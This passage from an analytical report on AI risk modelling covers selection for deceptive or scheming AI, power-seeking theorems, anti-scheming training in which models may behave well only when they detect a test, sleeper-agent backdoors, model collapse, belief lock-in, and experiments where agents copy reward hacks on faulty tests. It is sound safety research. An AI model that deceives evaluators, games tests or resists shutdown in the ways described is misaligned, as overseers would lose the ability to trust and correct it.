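In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and can select for docility. Developers also copy ideas from rivals and redesign systems in large steps, which weakens the inheritance that natural selection needs. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts that selection works in software as well as in living things, so the dispute is over what developers select for.

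The domestication argument also depends on whether selection favors honest or deceptive systems. Breeders select for the docility they can see, and an AI system might only appear docile. In the example above, developers breed honest systems if they catch 7% of deceptive acts, but deceptive ones if they catch 3%. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

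### A theorem about capability and deception

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, turns the selection argument into a theorem. AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each line of successors gets, which is its fitness. Harris writes an AI system's fitness as a sum:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

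Systems inherit capability and deception independently, and any level of one can occur with any level of the other. Harris shows that average fitness approaches its highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which produces only further copies of itself. The highest fitness total requires the maximum of both traits, so the population ends up with both.

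Without the locked copies, selection doesn't guarantee improvement. If each system designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever, because there is no better line to replace the declining one.

Harris states that the result applies if deception adds to fitness. If deception reduces fitness overall, the honest strategy contributes the most, and the same theorem predicts honesty. The result also depends on deception and capability being independent. Suppose a system has to divide its effort, putting a share s into deception and the rest into capability, so that its fitness is (1 − s) + bs. Its fitness is highest with no deception when b is 0.5 and with only deception when b is 2, so neither value produces a system that maximises both deception and capability.

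Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks rather than by human judgement. This could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, though systems might still score well without doing what the task was meant to measure.

### Measuring the reward for deception

Researchers can also measure the rewards. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes games between three types of AI agent. The researchers put each type's average payoff against every other into a replicator model with equal starting shares. In one game, a single type took over from almost any mixture. Whether selection favoured a type depended on measured payoffs rather than values the modeller chose, although the choice of games still affected the result.

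*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that deception wins when AI agents learn from competition. Agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, and another AI system, acting as the client, chose a winner based on the bidders' public statements. After each session, agents could revise their own instructions. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%, although nobody had told it that deception was allowed.

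An auditor with access to the bidders' private information identified the lies, but only afterwards. The audit had no effect on who won, so in terms of the replicator example, the penalty was zero. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture long-term reputation. It also can't support their conclusion that deception is evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare honest agents couldn't displace it, because each agent revised its instructions only once and there was no population in which one strategy could displace another.

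The comparison with honesty is also weak because, judged by the number of deceptive claims, the experiment had no honest group. Agents that Ying and colleagues steered towards honesty often won, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract when steered this way. But it also made more than five distinct deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without steering. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

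Other models give deception an advantage by limiting what its victims can work out. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, define a "deception bonus", the extra payoff from misleading an opponent about one's future moves. The opponent responds only to how often the player has made each move, so it can't suspect a trick. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that even approximating the best deceptive payoff against one common kind of learner is computationally intractable in general, so a bonus that exists in theory may be hard to obtain. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) assumes that a deceived player can't reason about whether the other side is lying, and acknowledges that skilled deceivers would probably have less of an advantage if deception were less powerful.

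### Different motives, the same behaviour

Researchers often use *scheming* to mean deception in which an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later. Selection may be unable to distinguish a schemer from other systems. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three kinds of system that could all earn the maximum reward. One wants reward or something close to it, another schemes, and the third has a patchwork of habits that happen to score well. If they behave identically in training, each round of selection multiplies their relative odds by exactly 1, so the odds are unchanged even after a thousand rounds.

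Inspection before release can change those odds in either direction. Suppose a test catches half of the reward-seekers but only 10% of the schemers, who have more reason to look trustworthy. Each test then multiplies the odds of schemers to reward-seekers by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Five independent tests multiply them nearly 19-fold. If the test instead catches 60% of the schemers, five tests cut the odds to about a third of their original value.

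A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out how AI systems might change their goals by reflecting on them, and that this could be the most important influence. Even within the model, when rewards are equal, the result depends on how likely each motive was to begin with, which counting arguments are meant to estimate.

### Counting goals

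Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known counting argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). To earn high reward without scheming, an AI system needs fairly specific goals. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it survive to pursue that goal. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

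Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning gives a false result elsewhere. Their example, which *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes, is a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is 19,999 raised to a power of more than 99 million. Nearly all of these functions get most other problems wrong. By the counting argument, the network should have memorised its examples and failed on everything else, but it learned to add.

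Carlsmith answered that someone who knew nothing about how networks learn would have been reasonable to take memorisation seriously. One failed prediction doesn't make counts worthless when there is little other evidence. To show that scheming is unlikely, critics would have to identify why training avoids memorisation and show that it avoids schemers for the same reason. If the reason is that training favours simplicity, it might even favour schemers, because a schemer's goal can be very simple. Carlsmith conceded that the argument isn't rigorous and that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh it.

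The disagreement is easier to see with weights included:

odds of scheming = (scheming goals/honest goals) × (average weight of a scheming goal/average weight of an honest one)

A goal's weight is how likely training is to produce it. Suppose scheming goals outnumber honest ones by a million to one, and the weight halves for every extra bit of information needed to describe the system. The table shows how the odds of getting a schemer change if schemers take more bits to describe than honest systems.

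| Extra bits needed for a schemer | Odds of a schemer to an honest system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 10 | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 20 | about even |
| 30 | about 1 to 1,000 |

If schemers were 10 bits simpler instead, the odds would be about a billion to one. Nobody has measured this difference, and people disagree about whether schemers are simpler. A schemer may need less information to state its goal, but more machinery to work out when to hide it.

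The count is as uncertain as the weights. Wanting as many paperclips as possible in 50 years and wanting them in 51 years could count as two goals or one. Honest goals can also be split this way, since there are many slightly different versions of following instructions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who also uses counting arguments, agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said that his own arguments either count settings of the network's parameters or give programs weights based on their length. The relevant quantity is probably the share of the parameter space that leads to scheming, which researchers don't know how to calculate.

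An unweighted count of goals builds in its conclusion, because no experiment on training can change how many goals people can describe. Carlsmith avoids this by using the count as a starting point that evidence can revise. Belrose and Pope's reply removes one reason to expect scheming, but it isn't evidence that honest systems are likely.

### The power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more precise counting result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a position as the best score an agent can reach from it, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on gives a choice of nine others. If each outcome's score under a goal is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best score averages 0.5 after shutdown and 0.9 after staying on. Each of the ten outcomes is equally likely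 to score highest, so staying on is better for 90% of goals.

That figure comes from the distribution over goals. Suppose training makes shutdown attractive, so that its score is the highest of 81 random draws, while each of the nine other outcomes still gets one draw. Shutdown then has the highest of the 90 draws with probability 81/90, so 90% of goals favour shutting down.

Turner and colleagues' theorem also covers this case, but only by counting again, this time over every way of relabelling the outcomes. The advantage of 81 draws could go to any of the ten outcomes, and in nine of those ten versions the agent usually stays on, so the theorem is correct that most versions favour staying on. But developers who train a system to accept shutdown aren't choosing among the ten versions at random.

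The 2021 theorem also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022) weakens that assumption by covering decision processes that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. This makes the result more relevant to trained systems, but it does not show which parameters training will produce.

Turner now doubts that these results bear on real AI. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner writes of being "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" after two papers on them, and regrets the thousands of hours spent on the theorems. Turner accepts the proofs but objects to using them to predict what training produces.

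Turner's criticism also has limits, since it concerns models that first learn to imitate text and then receive light training from human feedback. When a commenter asked about training a system for a very long time to achieve outcomes, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency may well produce agency. Much of the training behind today's AI agents rewards outcomes, so this exception matters more now than it did in 2024.

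### Experiments on training against deception

If training against deception changes a system's behaviour only when it expects a test, the system will score as more honest without becoming much safer. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, examined this possibility in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% on 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks.

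Two different changes could produce that fall. The model might have become about 30 times less likely to act covertly. Or it might have kept its old 13% rate whenever it classified the situation as real, while learning to recognise 97% of tests and behave well in them. The measured rate would then be 3% of 13%, which is also about 0.4%. In real use, the first model would act covertly in about 0.4% of such situations and the second in up to 13%.

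The researchers found evidence that awareness of being tested played some part. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. They therefore could not rule out that awareness explained some of the improvement. This doesn't show that awareness explained all of the improvement, and the extreme case above is only an illustration.

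MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a clearer split between chat and agent behaviour in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks, and its behaviour also got worse on unrelated tests. Standard safety training with chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was effective, so the failure came partly from the narrow range of situations in the training, which developers can widen.

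A similar problem can arise when developers keep training a model on close variants of the tests it fails. The model may learn to behave well only in tests, or become better at noticing them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers need to know what a model is really doing to tell whether it has become less deceptive or its deception has become less visible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues knew this because they had deliberately trained a model to misbehave when it saw a particular trigger. Training against the bad behaviour taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so it still misbehaved when it saw the trigger but looked safe otherwise. This shows that safety training can hide a problem instead of removing it, but not that ordinary training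 creates such problems, since the researchers had put this one there.

Planted cases are also the best way to estimate d, the detection rate that determines the outcome of the replicator example. Suppose monitors catch three deceptive acts in 10,000 runs. There may have been only three, or there may have been 60, in which case the monitors caught 5%, exactly the threshold. If developers plant 100 deceptive acts and the monitors catch seven, the estimate of d is 7%. But with so few cases, the true rate could easily be 3%, so developers would need to plant thousands to be confident which side of the threshold d is on. Even then, the estimate would apply only to deception that resembles the planted cases.

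## Checking what re-enters the loop in models of AI feedback

Selection spreads behaviours that earn more reward than their rivals, but AI output can also change later systems just by entering their training data. Companies train models on web text that earlier models helped to write, and people form opinions by talking to chatbots that learned from people. Anyone modelling such a loop has to decide what feeds back into each round and what else comes in from outside. In some well-known dynamical models, this choice determines whether the loop runs away.

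### Fitting a curve to its own output

*Model collapse* is the decay of AI models trained on synthetic data, meaning the output of other models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, explained it with a normal distribution, or bell curve. They start with M real measurements and calculate their mean and variance. They then draw M new numbers from the bell curve with that mean and variance, discard the old numbers, and repeat.

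Each sample mean differs slightly from the previous generation's mean by chance, and the errors accumulate because the next generation starts from that sample mean. If σ² is the original variance and each generation has M numbers, the average squared error in the mean after n generations is nσ²/M, which grows without limit. The variance also changes at random, but by percentages, so a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves it 1% lower. With 100 numbers per generation, it typically drops to about 36% of its original value after 100 generations and to 0.004% after 1,000. Shumailov and colleagues prove that it eventually goes to zero.

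Rare items disappear first. If a word makes up one in every M words of text, a sample of M words misses it 37% of the time. Once a generation has missed it, no later generation can learn it.

All of this depends on throwing the old numbers away. The paper's general recipe for the next generation's data is a mixture:

new data = α × (output of the new model) + β × (previous data) + γ × (original data)

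The three shares add up to 1, and the theorems set β and γ to zero. The article originally misprinted this condition as α = γ = 0, which would have excluded the new model's output from the data. An *Author Correction* (2025) fixed it eight months later.

With β and γ at zero, the variance goes to zero for every finite M, so more data only delays the collapse. If γ is 0.1, the original data keep pulling the mean back, and its squared error levels off at about 5.3 times its first value. By this report's test, collapse is built into the theorems, because they exclude a plausible alternative that reverses the conclusion.

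Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The later models predicted real text less well, but the degradation was only minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, changed only the loop's assumption about old data. They added each generation's output to the existing data and trained the next model on all of it.

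The effect is easiest to follow for a mean. Suppose the first estimate is m, from real data. The second data set has a mean of m + e₂, where e₂ is a chance error, so the pile as a whole has a mean of m + e₂/2. The third has a mean of m + e₂/2 + e₃, and averaging all three gives m + e₂/2 + e₃/3. Each new error counts for less because it enters a bigger pile. Squared errors add up as

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²

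and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same result for linear regression, where earlier work had shown that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to n. They also describe a case in between, in which the data set grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of its value in the first generation.

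| Generation | Data replaced | Data replaced, but growing | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| No limit | unlimited | unlimited | 1.645 |

The middle column shows that a larger data set alone is not enough. The last column is more surprising, since only 1% of the data is real by generation 100. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the bound beyond linear regression, again with the original data kept in every generation.

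Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on simple children's stories. Each generation got worse at predicting the original stories when new data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated. In a control where the data grew but was entirely synthetic, the models still got worse, but more slowly, as the table would suggest. Models that generate molecular structures gave a similar result. But in models that generate faces, the error kept rising slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

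One possible reason for the slow rise is that the regression model contains only random errors, which partly cancel. Real models also make systematic errors, such as favouring common phrases. Suppose every model's output is off by b in the same direction. With accumulation, the total shift after n generations is b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows without limit. It is 1.9b after 10 generations and 4.2b after 100, compared with 9b and 99b under replacement. Accumulation therefore slows this drift a great deal but doesn't stop it. If half of every later batch is new real data, the shift never exceeds b.

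The reassuring result therefore has the same fault as the alarming one. It holds for every noise level and sample size in the model, but a plausible kind of error that the model leaves out would reverse it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that when data accumulate, well-behaved models avoid collapse but others still collapse severely.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. Some count any increase in error, while others require an error that grows forever. Others concern the loss of variety or rare cases, or the appearance of material that no real source would produce.

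Two groups disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. In the graph, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The group that made the graph counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only unlimited growth. Under the first definition, the factor of 1.645 in the table also counts as collapse.

Even for the bell curve, the average over runs differs from what happens in a typical run. The average squared error in the mean grows forever because of a few extreme runs. In a typical run, the variance shrinks until the mean can hardly move, and half of all runs end within about 0.8 original standard deviations of the true mean. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by the chance that a single run fails, which would avoid this problem with averages.

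The speed of collapse also matters. The bell curve's variance typically takes about 0.7M generations to halve, which is 69 generations with 100 numbers and nearly 700,000 with a million. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise find that forgetting takes a long time in simple distributions when samples are large. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in one of Shumailov's own models, companies could train trillions of AI models before total collapse became noticeable. That is a good answer to fears of total collapse, but it doesn't address the loss of rare items, since a word can disappear in a single generation. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation paper, accept that some rare material will be lost and say that nobody knows how much.

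### Mixed, filtered and limited data

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest opposing result. It holds the total amount of data fixed, so that synthetic data displaces real data, and finds that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. It also defines synthetic data as data whose distribution differs from that of real data, which introduces the systematic error that the regression model left out.

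A small example shows what follows. Suppose a share s of the data is off by b and the rest is real. The squared error in the mean is then roughly

σ²/N + (sb)²

where N is the amount of data. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. With σ at 1, b at 0.5 and s at 1%, the two terms are equal at N = 40,000, and beyond that extra data helps less and less. "Collapse" here means that adding data stops paying off, which can happen while the error stays small and bounded. The two camps can both be right, since they ask different questions.

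*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, but *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a more precise condition for networks of models that learn from each other. A model collapses if there is a path to it from a model cut off from stable sources of data. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its source is stable, so measuring the share of synthetic data doesn't show whether a model will collapse.

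Filtering is another way to bring in outside information, because the checker has information the model lacks. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that a checked subset can do much better than unchecked synthetic data, and in some settings better than the full set of human-written data. But checkers also make errors, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that the benefit depends on the checker's bias, how selective it is and how much synthetic data there is. Developers also build such checks in from the start. For example, *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) trains each new model from the same base model on all the data verified so far.

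*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) looks for the share of AI-rewritten text in the training data that gives the best model for a given amount of computing power. By its formula, rewriting half the data with a model as large as the one being trained increases the computing power needed by a third.

Accumulation followed by selection best matches the large-scale training that produces a new model. Training a model doesn't remove older text from the web, and leading companies already hold large collections of older human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also point to Meta's Llama models, whose training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words) to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. This growth is good evidence against the fixed-size data sets in the early theorems, but weaker evidence for the π²/6 bound, because token counts don't show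 how much of the text was synthetic or how much new human text was added.

No company trains on all the accumulated data. If each model trains on a random sample of it, as large as the original data set, the squared error in an estimated mean still levels off, as long as errors are random. It does so at about 2.9 times its first value, compared with 1.645 times when each model trains on all the data.

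### When the loop runs through people

The result of a model of human beliefs also depends on outside information. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which people and an AI system all try to estimate an unknown quantity. People tell the AI what they think, the AI combines their views and reports back, and people treat the report as independent evidence although it partly repeats their own opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI learns from their updated beliefs, so the double counting continues.

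The equations are simplest for one party whose own belief comes back to it. In each round it makes a new observation, with error variance σ². The precision of its own evidence, meaning one divided by the variance, is then

pₜ = t/σ²

after t rounds. Its total confidence also includes the echo of its earlier belief, to which it gives a weight w:

qₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁ + w qₜ

Its belief ν is the average of its own evidence and the echo, weighted by these amounts, where m is the average of its observations:

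νₜ₊₁ = (pₜ₊₁mₜ₊₁ + w qₜνₜ)/qₜ₊₁

Outside evidence enters through p, which grows by 1/σ² per round, in a straight line. The echo multiplies by w. If w is below 1, the evidence keeps up and the belief converges on the truth, though with too much confidence. If w is above 1, the echo grows exponentially and swamps everything that arrives later. For one AI and N − 1 people, Qiu and colleagues find the corresponding threshold:

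(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

where λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each person's stated confidence and λ₂ is how far people trust the AI's. Above the threshold, they conclude, the group locks in a false belief. (The theorem as printed is about m, which always converges on the truth; the proof is about ν.)

"False" here means not exactly right, so even a small error counts. Solving the equations for w above 1 shows that the final belief is a weighted average of all the observations, with weights that fall by a factor of w each round. The final belief is therefore only as accurate as a simple average of a limited number of observations.

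| Weight of the echo, w | Observations the final belief is worth | Typical final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | unlimited | 0 |
| 1.01 | 201 | 0.07σ |
| 1.1 | 21 | 0.22σ |
| 2 | 3 | 0.58σ |

Just above the threshold, then, the group ends up nearly right but far too confident. This is still a problem if the facts change, because no new evidence can shift its belief.

Changing σ does not affect the threshold. Observations ten times as accurate make the final error ten times smaller, but the group stops learning just as early. The threshold does depend on how fast evidence arrives. If the evidence gained per round grows by 20% each time, the belief converges on the truth for any w below 1.2. It also converges if people always give their own evidence some fixed share of the weight, however high the echo's stated confidence. With a share of 5%, the gap between the belief and the evidence halves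 about every 14 rounds. Lock-in therefore follows from the value of w only if evidence arrives at a constant rate and people take the echo's stated confidence at face value.

Qiu and colleagues call their condition relatively weak because, with 100 people, it requires only that λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed 0.1. Whether it is weak depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. If both values stay at 0.1 and a million people use the AI, the left-hand side of the condition is about 10,000. If the AI instead divides a total trust of 1 among its users, the left-hand side equals λ₂ whatever the group's size, and lock-in never happens while people trust the AI less than themselves. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people tend to scale down their trust as groups grow.

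The paper's evidence doesn't measure these parameters. In a simulation, 100 AI agents consulted an AI authority about political topics and converged on extreme views. They received no outside evidence, and the instruction to take an unambiguous stance may have pushed them to the extremes. Qiu and colleagues also studied 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. The variety of value-laden topics fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Variety turned downwards when new model versions arrived, but the researchers say they aren't certain why.

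Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, remove the double counting from the equations. Their model keeps a list of distinct observations, and a report that only repeats one of them adds nothing. This effectively sets w to zero, so lock-in can't occur. They then trained two small language models to behave this way. After eight repetitions of old evidence, conventionally trained versions shifted by about one unit of log-odds, enough to move a belief from 50% to 73%. The new training cut the shift by about 90%, and the models still responded to new evidence.

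This shows that double counting is avoidable when the AI knows where each report came from. The prompts supplied that information, and Huang and colleagues treat finding it as a separate problem. They also simulated a loop in which a more confident AI caused people to repeat its claims more often. The new training helped in this loop too. But the loop lasted only three rounds, and people could add at most three repetitions per round, so the test couldn't have shown runaway feedback.

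### Measuring how cheating spreads

A transmission rate is one loop parameter that researchers can measure directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could either submit code that failed the test or report the fault.

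The most useful experiment for a modeller varied how many cheats an agent saw in a record of its teammates' work, each marked as accepted. With 78 agents in each condition, the shares that cheated were:

| Model | No cheats seen | One | Three | Viewers per cheat needed to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 2.4 |

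The last column turns these results into a threshold like the epidemic model's R₀ = 1. Seeing one cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate by 77 percentage points. If two agents see each cheat, and neither sees any other, each cheat causes 1.54 new ones on average and cheating spreads. If only one agent sees it, it causes 0.77 and the chain dies out. Seeing two or three cheats raised the rate little more than seeing one, so a model that multiplied the rate by the number of cheats seen would overstate the spread.

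Agents also start cheating without an example, as the first column shows. For GPT-5.6 Luna, much of this cheating came from a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 agents that worked alone with nothing to copy and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that worked in a team with an empty record and did not read it.

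The rate of cheating depends on how the system treats earlier cheats. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all cheats but left them in the record, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well when the cheat had no label (20% cheated) but poorly when the record had accepted it (82%). Within one conversation, agents who had seen a cheat earlier were also more likely to cheat on a new problem; 70% did, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. A model of the loop would therefore need to include what agents remember as well as what they see.

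Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but warnings held it to 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Those last two figures don't give a transmission rate. In a network with 191 free agents, 11% is 21 cheaters, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of the 21 had not copied it. A separate experiment suggests why: when agents saw six honest teammates fail the test, 14% cheated without having seen anyone cheat. A third of the agents in the network experiment also worked on a second problem, and none of them cheated. If the 2% includes them, part of the gap between 44% and 2% arises because the problems differed.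 The experiments that randomly assigned what agents saw don't have this weakness.

The rates may not carry over to other models or tasks. About 80% of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with an impossible test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, which puts its copying rate here below about 4%. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

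Outside the laboratory, it is harder to separate copying from a shared inclination to cheat. In one incident discussed in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The foundation considers it unclear how strongly the board spread cheating, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Counting the readers who went on to cheat would then exaggerate the board's influence. A developer could get a better estimate by replaying the task in a sealed environment and choosing at random which agents see the board.

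## Varying the whole model, and what agreement between models shows

The spread of cheating in Vaid's experiments depended on several things at once, and most models likewise have several uncertain inputs. Modellers often test a model by changing one input, noting the effect, and resetting that input before changing the next. If the conclusion holds after each change, they call it robust.

A result has *parameter robustness* if it still holds when the numbers in a model change. It has *structural robustness* if it still holds when the equations, the variables or the available actions change. Changing one number at a time is a weak test of parameter robustness and doesn't test structural robustness.

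### Why changing one input at a time misses so much

Suppose a model has three inputs, each with a lowest and a highest plausible value. The possible combinations fill a cube, with the modeller's best guesses at the centre. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) explains that moving only one input to its limit leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner, where all three inputs are extreme.

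Varying one input at a time reaches only points within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With three inputs, the ball fills about half of the cube. With ten, it fills about 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* introduced this geometric argument, and *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) points out that even 0.25% greatly overstates the coverage, because the points form only a thin cross inside the ball. Testing ten inputs one at a time at their upper and lower limits takes 21 runs, including one at the centre, and none of them comes near any of the space's 1,024 corners.

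If the effects of a model's inputs add up, changing the inputs one at a time is enough to predict the output exactly for every combination of their extreme values. Saltelli (2016) compares this method to total blindness about what a model does when all its inputs can vary, which is too strong for such models. But a modeller usually has to try some combinations to find out whether the effects add up.

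In a formula that METR (2026) used in a July note on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, they don't:

U = M^β

M is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, β is the share of their time that researchers spend on coding, and U is how much faster research goes as a result. The formula assumes that AI speeds up nothing else. If coding becomes eight times as fast and takes up half of researchers' time, U is √8, or about 2.83.

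Now suppose that M could be 2 or 8 and β could be 0.25 or 0.75, with all four combinations equally likely. The table shows U for each.

| | Coding takes 25% of the time | Coding takes 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Coding is 2 times as fast | 1.19 | 1.68 |
| Coding is 8 times as fast | 1.68 | 4.76 |

If both inputs start low, raising either one alone gives 1.68, and someone who tried only those changes might report that research never becomes twice as fast. Raising both gives 4.76, while adding the two separate gains to the starting value would have predicted only 2.17.

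### Measuring interactions with Sobol indices

The mathematician Ilya Sobol developed a way to measure how much each input matters when all of them vary. The *first-order Sobol index* of an input X is

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the model's result, and E[Y|X] is the average result when X is held at a particular value and the other inputs vary. The index is therefore the share of the variance in the result that comes from X alone.

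In the example, U averages 1.44 when M is 2 and 3.22 when M is 8. The variance of these two averages is 0.80. The variance of all four values of U is 2.01, so the index of M is 0.80/2.01, or about 40%. By symmetry, the index of β is also 40%. The remaining 20% of the variance comes from the interaction between M and β, which changing them one at a time can't reveal.

When inputs are independent, the indices for single inputs and for all their combinations add up to one. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015) also describes a *total index*, which adds an input's own share to the shares of all the interactions it takes part in. Here the total index of each input is about 60%. A total index much larger than the first-order index indicates that the input's effect depends on the other inputs.

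These indices depend on the ranges as well as the equation, so narrowing a range can make a parameter that decides the result look unimportant. If β could only be 0.45 or 0.55, its first-order index would fall from 40% to about 5%, and a modeller could report that the time spent on coding hardly matters.

An index based on variance may also fail to measure what is in dispute, which is often whether the result crosses a threshold. A modeller can instead set Y to 1 when the conclusion holds and 0 when it doesn't. The conclusion "research is at least twice as fast" holds in only one of the four cells. Each input then has a first-order index of one third, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third.

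A model with many inputs has too many combinations to run them all, so Saltelli recommends spreading the runs as evenly as possible across the whole input space. This finds interactions between inputs, but it can't justify the ranges chosen for them, such as Davidson and Houlden's range for the returns ratio.

### Changing the equations, variables and actions

Varying M and β can't show what happens if METR's formula is wrong. The formula is a Cobb–Douglas function, a common starting point in economics, which sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work to 1.

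Suppose instead that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and that coding takes half the time. If coding becomes eight times as fast, an hour of research now takes 30 minutes of other work and just under four minutes of coding, so research is only 1.78 times as fast. If code could fully replace other work, researchers would spend all their time coding and research would be eight times as fast. The inputs are the same in each case, so the choice of formula alone changes the answer from 1.78 to 8. The dispute over how well AI labour can replace experiments was also about which equation to fit.

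Adding a missing variable can reverse a result completely. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, discusses the claim that species which breed faster have smaller populations on average. According to Levins, this follows from the logistic equation

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the population, r is its maximum growth rate and K is the number its environment can support. But if predators also remove a share p of the population per unit of time, the equation needs an extra term, −px. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger for species that breed faster. With p at 0.1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 50% to 80% of K.

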